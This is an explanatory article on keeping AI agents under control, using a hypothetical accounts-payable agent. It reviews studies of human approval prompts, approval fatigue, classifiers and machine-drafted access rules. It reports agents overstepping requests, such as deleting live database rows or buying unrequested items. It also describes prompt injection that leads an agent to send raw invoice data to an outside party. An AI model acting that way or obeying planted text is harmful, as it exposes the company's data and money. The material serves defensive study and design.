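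- Separate credentials: Give the agent its own login, which lets it request payments but not edit rules or issue approvals. If it hands work to a second agent, that agent should receive some or all of the first agent's permissions and never any extra ones, as in *AgentCap*.
- Read-only access: If the agent needs to see the rules, let it read them without being able to change them. An administrator can test this by trying to edit a harmless test rule from the agent's account with each tool the agent has. Every attempt should fail.
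- Signed changes: Have the finance director sign each new version of the policy with a secret key that the agent cannot use. The checking program should reject any version without a valid signature. It should also reject old versions, since last year's policy may have a valid signature but looser limits.
- Refusal when the checker is unavailable: Block every consequential action if the program cannot load a valid policy, read the vendor list or reach the approver. The company can test this by disconnecting the policy server and asking the agent to pay one dollar. The payment should fail, even if the agent's software would normally continue without the missing rules.

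## Do people catch dangerous requests?

Signatures and separate logins can keep an "ask" rule in force, but the rule protects the company only if the person answering rejects dangerous requests. If a bookkeeper approves every payment above 500 dollars, the rule gives no more protection than an "allow" rule and delays the payments. Researchers have begun to measure how people answer agents' requests. The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to human approval.

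### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For its August 2026 article on auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the auto mode classifier's decisions on the same commands.

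The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
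| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 with the classifier alone. Detection would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. The same things seem to have made commands look harmless to both. However, these testers were also answering all the routine requests. Someone who saw only the few requests that a classifier had passed on to them might read them more carefully, so the extra 0.6 points may understate what a person could add.

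Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 5% of the dangerous commands that appeared after 50 or more prompts, compared with about 17% of those that appeared early. The classifier's rate didn't change. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them. Kodathala and colleagues had to assume a rate of fatigue for their simulated approvers, whereas Anthropic measured something close to it. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, part of the decline comes from which testers got that far.

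### Limits of the comparison

The testers weren't guarding their own systems, so they didn't risk their jobs, as a developer might by approving the deletion of her company's database. People who know they are being evaluated often take more care, though. Developers at work probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the experiment can't show how many more. Even if they caught three times as many as the testers, that would be about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

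A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study. In its March test on ordinary work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, so it probably wasn't refusing everything in this study either.

The more serious limit is that Anthropic chose obviously dangerous commands, which suits a classifier. On the deliberately ambiguous requests that Ji, Li and colleagues wrote, auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. A substituted command also gives people no chance to use knowledge the model lacks, such as which invoice the finance director wants to hold back. The experiment is good evidence against using people to spot bad commands in a stream of routine ones, but much weaker evidence against asking a bookkeeper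 whether the company owes a supplier money.

### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. In March 2026 it reported 93%, a figure that *Let the Agent Do It?* also cites. Neither rate proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

When Claude Code presents a plan and asks for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Presumably most of the rejected plans were not dangerous, and the user just wanted the work done differently. Still, the figure shows that users don't approve whatever appears on the screen. They often disagree when they are asked about the whole task, in ordinary prose, before the agent has done anything.

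A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle files, found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains.

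Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

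This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Developers who keep manual approval may do so because they work on live systems, where an agent can do more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.63 manual sessions per 1,000 and 0.72 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Those flagging rates are invented, but without the real ones the data can't establish which mode leads to less harm overall.

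### What programmers say and what they notice

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, independent researchers Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since people are describing their own lapses. One interviewee complained that close reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

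However, about three quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do this in practice, they already sort requests by risk, and a policy that automatically approved harmless reads would save them that work.

A laboratory study gives reason to doubt such self-descriptions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 programmers review code from an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't reveal. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewing finished code gives people more time and material than a permission prompt does, yet the programmers still couldn't tell from their confidence whether they had checked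 enough.

Programmers became more alert after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came right after one whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With only 11 cases in the second group, the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, it would be unwise to rely on last month's incident to keep a bookkeeper careful this month.

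### Requests in plain language

Like most people who will use an accounts agent, Yan's 113 participants weren't programmers. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

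In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. But the two studies differ in nearly everything. Yan's participants faced 18 requests in ordinary English, more than a third of which needed closer checking, while Anthropic's testers faced a long series of technical commands that included only one bad one.

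What Yan's participants thought of an action also affected whether they approved it. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, while 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. The user hadn't asked for the call, but many people might be glad of it, so an approval in this study is not always an error.

In a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10 to the participant. These people answered fewer questions but blocked slightly less, 53.9%. The group that wrote rules in advance blocked the least, but the rules were rarely the cause. They covered four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. Some of these approvals contradicted what participants had said before the task.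 In 56 cases, a participant had to decide on an action they had said the agent should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

Yan's scenario was scripted, with no real money or messages at stake. Of the 35 people in the rule-writing group, 19 joined after random assignment had ended, but excluding them gave a similar result.

Better information can help people recognise a harmful request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look innocent unless the approver knows what came before. In one of them, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks innocent because the tool and the recipient are permitted and the file has an ordinary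 name.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
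| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts in any form. It is uncertain whether the consequence summary worked better than the log, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to about 4 points more. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because only 20 people saw each display and no plan was registered in advance.

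Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, although they were alert and half the requests they saw were harmful. Decisions also took twice as long as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, fifty requests would take a bookkeeper nearly half an hour, and by the end she might no longer be reading them. A display like this is practical for a few decisions a day.

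### The precedent of browser warnings

Wang and colleagues propose better approval prompts for worn-out approvers, and they point to browser warnings as the precedent. So many people ignored early warnings about websites' security certificates that some commentators wanted to drop the warnings. Wang and colleagues cite 2015 research as evidence that compliance and security both improved after designers made the warnings simpler and rarer.

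The browser precedent shows that high rates of careless clicking aren't inevitable, and Hossain and colleagues' results also suggest this. But a browser shows its warning after a program has found something wrong with a certificate, so the warning is itself evidence of a problem. Most agents' approval prompts appear because an action belongs to a certain class, and nearly all actions in that class are fine. Making these prompts as rare as browser warnings would require a written rule or a model to decide which requests a person never sees. The precedent therefore supports combining people with automatic checks more than it supports having people approve everything.

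People can also miss the problem when a warning is well timed. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. After a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong, compared with 20.0% when a reminder appeared beside every reply and 25.0% when an alert interrupted the work because the agent's output was suspicious. These people were using an agent's output rather than answering permission requests, so the percentages don't transfer directly to them.

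### Requests that people can judge

People seem to do best when they face few decisions, when each decision covers a complete piece of work, and when they can understand what will happen. The evidence for these three conditions varies in strength. Anthropic's decline from 17% to 5% supports keeping the number of decisions low, but in Yan's study a reduction from 18 requests to 10 brought no visible benefit, perhaps because 18 requests aren't enough to tire anyone. The strongest evidence is for making requests easy to understand, and it comes from Hossain and colleagues' comparison of displays.

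The case for whole decisions rests mostly on the 39% of plans that users reject, but rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily show that a user could find a dangerous step hidden in it. A whole decision can also be too big to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster when the agent asked for confirmation along the way than when it asked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checks along the way. That experiment measured time and preference, so it doesn't show that participants caught more harm.

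Watching the agent continuously is a poor substitute. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised browser agents avoided some manipulative web pages, mainly by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But following the agent's plan and actions side by side narrowed their attention and tired them, and some missed actions while looking at the other half of the screen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents, which found that the method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. It is safer to keep bad requests from reaching people than to rely on people to catch them.

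Programs can do much of that. Hossain and colleagues also let the program that tracks the source of a file's contents block actions without involving a person. With one agent, the number of runs with a harmful action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100.

For the accounts agent, the bookkeeper shouldn't have to compare account numbers, because a program can do that repeatedly without becoming less accurate. She could get one short weekly list of the larger payments, with anything unusual at the top, such as a bill twice its normal size. Each line should show what the company is paying for and how the amount compares with earlier bills. She can tell whether the paper arrived and whether the price is right, which the checking program and the classifier may have no way to detect.

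The company can also test the bookkeeper using Anthropic's method. Every month or two, the finance director could add a false invoice to the list, with the payment disabled, and see whether she refuses it. If she regularly approves the false ones, the list is too long, too vague or sent too often, and the company should fix that before relying on her approval for real payments.

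## Do written rules say what their authors meant?

Even a bookkeeper who spots every false invoice can refuse only the ones the rules send her. The checking program applies each rule exactly as written, including any mistakes. If the finance director means to allow 500 dollars a month for each vendor but writes only "up to 500 dollars", the program will apply the limit to each payment.

### Permission to run any command

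The best data on the rules people write for themselves come from coding agents. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule allowing shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command.

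An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, so a rule allowing every Python command allows any program the agent can write in Python. Such a program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other shell commands. Forbidding the usual delete command doesn't prevent deletion, because Python can delete files without it.

Many of these users probably wanted something narrower, such as letting the agent run a project's tests. Even allowing only the test command would have let the agent run nearly anything, because a coding agent usually edits the code that the tests run. A sandbox is a firmer limit because it restricts which files and websites a program can reach, whatever the program contains.

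If both percentages refer to all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, 48 of the 49.5 points are users with a rule that allows almost everything, and hardly anyone had written only narrow rules. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. These figures are about permissions, not accidents, and some users may work on disposable machines where an accident would do little harm. Anthropic also has a reason to publicise the figures, since it uses them to argue for auto mode.

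Auto mode suspends these permissions but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who returns to manual approval to watch the agent more closely could therefore end up with fewer checks than in auto mode.

The accounts agent's equivalent would be permission to use the bank's website, where it could do nearly anything an account holder can. If the agent instead had a tool that could pay only listed vendors, the person writing its rules would have far fewer chances to make a mistake.

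### Rules that a model drafts

Writing narrow rules takes time and some knowledge of a policy language, so several research groups have used language models to draft permanent rules from ordinary sentences.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, tried this with OpenAI's o1, then a leading model. Each rule in their language states what triggers it, which conditions to check and what to do, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For a household robot, o1 turned ten safety guidelines into rules that caught 70.96% of the unsafe actions, a measure called recall. The researchers also report a figure of 95.56%, which they describe in one place as precision, the share of blocked actions that were really unsafe, and in another as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped. The second description would contradict the recall.

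Some of o1's rules blocked too much, and others blocked too little. It turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Another rule was meant to keep the robot from misplacing a lighted candle, but it didn't check whether the robot was picking one up. The rules o1 wrote for a coding agent protected the sensitive files in its examples but missed similar files elsewhere. The researchers' hand-written rules for the robot did better. They stopped every hazardous task, and the robot still completed 54% of the safe ones, compared with 59% without any rules.

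A model can also miss a requirement. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had models look for security rules in the design documents of two company systems. The best model, again o1, found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had listed for a human resources system and 19.4% of those for a security monitoring system. Engineers reviewed policies made with this method and deployed both after minimal changes. Their approval is weak evidence that nothing was missing, because reviewers can spot a wrong rule by reading the draft but have to know the original documents to notice a missing one.

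Newer models probably find more of the rules. A study from 2026 suggests that they still make mistakes of the same kinds.

### A rule that forbids nothing

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked Claude to translate 372 sentences about who may do what into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. With a single prompt per sentence, Claude produced code for only 77. The researchers then checked for three kinds of error in those 77 drafts and in drafts of the same sentences from their own, more structured method.

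| What the sentence required | Errors with a single prompt | Errors with structured drafting |
|---|---|---|
| A working deny rule | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 8 |
| A condition about ownership | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 |
| A condition about status | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 9 |

These errors do happen, but the percentages come from too few cases to show how common they are. In an accounts department, for example, dropping the words "their own" from "vendors may view their own invoices" would let every vendor see its competitors' prices. Dropping "pending" from "the agent may cancel a pending payment" could lead the agent to try to cancel payments that have already gone through.

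The faulty deny rules are harder to notice. Typically, Claude set the default to "deny" and never wrote the prohibition itself. The same mistake in the accounts agent's policy would look like this:

```
INSTRUCTION
    The accounts agent must never change a vendor's bank details.

FAULTY DRAFT
    If no rule matches:   DENY.

CORRECT DRAFT
    If no rule matches:   DENY.
    DENY   the accounts agent any change to a vendor's bank details.

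A COLLEAGUE'S LATER ADDITION
    ALLOW  the accounts agent to edit vendor records.
```

The faulty draft compiles because it is a valid policy, and on its own it blocks a change of bank details. But it blocks the change only by default, so the colleague's later permission overrides it. That permission couldn't override the explicit prohibition in the correct draft.

Ordinary tests can miss a faulty deny rule. Five of the 77 single-prompt drafts had one, but only three drafts failed a test that used a request the policy should refuse, so at least two of the faulty drafts passed. A better test would add a broad permission to the policy and check that the prohibition still holds.

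### Drafting in steps

In the structured method, Claude first splits a sentence such as "Nurses may read prescriptions but may not change them" into two rules. For each rule, it identifies the decision, the person, the action, the resource, any condition and the purpose. A program checks these parts against the organisation's list of valid names before Claude writes the code. The program then compiles the code and returns any errors, for up to three rounds of correction. It also searches the original sentence for phrases such as "their own" or "pending", and sends the code back if the matching condition is missing.

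Structured drafting produced correct policies for 50.3% of the 372 sentences, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Most of the gap arose because the single prompt produced no code for 295 sentences. On the 77 sentences for which both methods produced code, structured drafting got 70 right and the single prompt got 57.

A policy counted as correct if it compiled, met a set of style rules and passed automatic tests. The system writes those tests from the same reading of the sentence that it used for the rule, and it adjusts some of them to fit the finished rule. The rule and its tests can therefore contain the same misunderstanding. The search for key phrases covers only ownership and status, so it would not detect that "during business hours" was missing.

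Another check is to translate the finished rule back into English and have a model compare it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that this check caught 94.6% of 650 planted errors. When the researchers ran it on the 1,148 rules their system had drafted from 714 sentences, it missed five errors, three of them in rules that had lost a condition. A rule without its condition still translates into a sensible sentence that closely resembles the original, which may be why the model accepted these rules.

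### A generator and two critics

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have one model, the generator, write Cedar rules and two critics check them. The generator receives the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and the organisation's written policy. The first critic is an ordinary program that looks for invalid syntax, names that don't match the tools, rules that contradict one another and rules that can never affect a decision. The second critic is a model that compares the rules with the original text. Both critics return the problems they find to the generator, which tries again.

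The first critic can detect a prohibition whose conditions no request could meet, but it can't detect the fault in the draft about bank details, because that draft contains no prohibition to check. The second critic might detect that the prohibition is missing, but it might also make the same error as the generator in interpreting the instruction.

Mondl and colleagues tested their system on an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. They report that it automatically covered more of the policy than an earlier team, which had programmed 23 of the rules by hand. They also replayed recordings of agents at work and counted how many runs the Cedar rules would have blocked. In recordings where the earlier team's safeguards were already active, the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 runs in which someone had tried to manipulate the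 agent.

A high block rate is good only if the blocked actions were wrong. The agent tried to write to the records in 86 of the ordinary runs, and the rules blocked 85 of those runs. The two rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate which patient it was dealing with and to get confirmation before writing anything. Perhaps the recorded agents broke these rules almost every time, or perhaps the Cedar versions were too strict. The researchers measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, but they didn't measure how much work an agent could still do under them. Some of the blocks came from rules that another model had copied from the earlier team's software, so those blocks aren't evidence about translating the written policy.

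### How ActGov looks for counterexamples

In *ActGov*, a model proposes rules using descriptions of the tools, records of ordinary tasks and records of successful attacks. The ordinary tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and the attacks reveal missing rules. The rules refer to a fixed list of facts about each tool call, such as whether the task permits the tool, where an argument came from and whether the destination is trusted. Each fact has a limited set of possible values, so a solver can check every combination.

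Let r be a combination of facts, v a decision, P the draft rules and A one of the safety requirements that the rules must meet. The solver looks for a counterexample:

∃ r, v : P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

The solver searches for a situation in which the rules give a decision that breaks the requirement. Suppose the requirement is that the accounts agent never pays an account number missing from the vendor list. A model drafts a rule that allows payments of up to 500 dollars if the vendor's name is on the list. The solver finds a counterexample, a 320-dollar payment to a listed name but an unlisted account. The model then revises the rule to check account numbers too. Once the solver finds no more counterexamples, administrators review the rules, and the system freezes them before the agent starts work.

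On AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks change along the way, this worked much better than Progent, which revises its rules during the task.

| Model running the agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Tasks completed, ActGov | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 15.0% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 20.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
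| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 21.7% | 60.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 3.3% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |

Part of ActGov's advantage comes from preparation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted its rules over ten rounds, with human review, using half of the benchmark's pairs of tasks and attacks. The test used the other half, but the same ordinary task may appear in both halves with different attacks. Progent had no such preparation. On the older AgentDojo benchmark, whose tasks are more predictable, Progent completed more tasks than ActGov when DeepSeek-v4-pro ran the agent (81.6% compared with 75.5%), but 0.8% of attacks got past Progent and none got past ActGov.

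Rules learned in one setting also worked badly in another. When the researchers applied the rules from AgentDojo to AgentDyn, the agent completed 10% of its tasks instead of 60%. No attacks succeeded, because the rules blocked nearly everything. A company that reused its accounts agent's rules for a travel-booking agent could expect similar trouble.

The researchers also tried shorter drafting runs without human review. Rules drafted by DeepSeek-v4-pro let the agent complete 53.3% of its tasks, while rules from two other models let it complete about 30%. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time in every case. These runs also used fewer rounds, less material and different models from the main test, so they don't show how much the human reviewers contributed.

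### Who decides the requirements

A solver proves that the rules agree with the stated requirements. It can't determine whether those requirements are right or complete. The revised payment rule never allows a payment to an unlisted account, but it would allow a second payment of the same invoice, because no requirement mentions duplicates.

The proof also depends on correct facts. While the agent works, ActGov uses a model to determine some of these facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model is wrong, the program will apply a proven rule to a false fact and may allow a harmful action.

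In *AutoCedar* (2026), reviewers settle a plan of what the policy should do before a model proposes Cedar rules, and a verifier checks each proposal against that plan. The resulting policies matched independently prepared reference policies in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. Among the runs that finished, every mismatch came from the plan. The paper therefore claims to verify policies only against the approved plan, "not against intent itself".

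The finance director should approve the plan for the accounts agent. A model can flag "small payments" as ambiguous, but the choice between risking a 500-dollar loss and having the bookkeeper approve every bill belongs to someone who knows the company's finances and will have to answer for the loss. The director needs to read only the requirements in plain English and a set of test payments like the one she uses to review a rule change, not the Rego or Cedar code.

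The test payments have to be able to expose a mistake. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system of rules for agents' tools, recommends scenarios from people who didn't write the rules, and mutation tests, in which someone deliberately damages a rule and checks whether any test fails. If the company had deleted the prohibition on changing bank details and every test had still passed, it would have learned that the tests that let the faulty draft through never checked that prohibition.

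### The cost of strict rules

People who worry about missing a danger tend to write rules that are too strict. Mondl and colleagues found in field testing that developers may switch off the protection completely if it stops the agent from being useful. A company therefore needs to measure how often its safeguards make the agent stop and ask.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Microsoft, propose measuring an agent's autonomy as the share of consequential actions it can carry out without human approval while security holds. If the accounts agent made 50 payments in a month and the bookkeeper had to approve eight of them, its autonomy would be 84%.

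In their experiments, the researchers use two related numbers. The first is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) ÷ (all tasks)

When k is zero, this is the share of tasks the agent finishes on its own, and with no limit on k, it is the ordinary completion rate. The researchers argue that earlier studies overstated how much security reduces task completion by comparing these two figures. Those studies required protected agents to work without any approvals but let unprotected agents take any action.

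The protected agents in the study label all data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted, and a consequential action needs approval if untrusted data may have influenced the decision to take it. An existing system called FIDES reduces approvals by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work, unless the model needs to read it. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, also takes the rules into account when it plans. If it has to read an untrusted email that lists ten tasks, it can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

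The researchers ran each agent on AgentDojo five times. These are the averages with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels data and asks only when the rules require it | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With a second model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). On a benchmark of simple browser tasks, such as posting a comment, Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attacks succeeded. Those tasks never required it to read what strangers had written. An accounts agent has to use the contents of invoices, so it would have to ask for approval more often.

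The experiments had no human participants. The researchers counted the approvals the rules required and assumed that a person would allow legitimate actions and stop harmful ones. They also assumed that the rules and labels were correct. Without that assumption, a low number of approvals could be a bad sign, because an agent with permission to run every Python command would rarely need approval. The number of approvals is therefore useful for comparing agents that enforce the same rules, but it can't show that the rules are right.

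Endorsing an email can also authorize more than approving a payment does. If the bookkeeper endorses a long email without noticing a planted line, the agent treats that line as trusted and can act on it without asking her again. The company could let her endorse a supplier's list of invoices to tell the agent which ones to process, but still require her to approve the exact payee, account and amount for each payment above 500 dollars.
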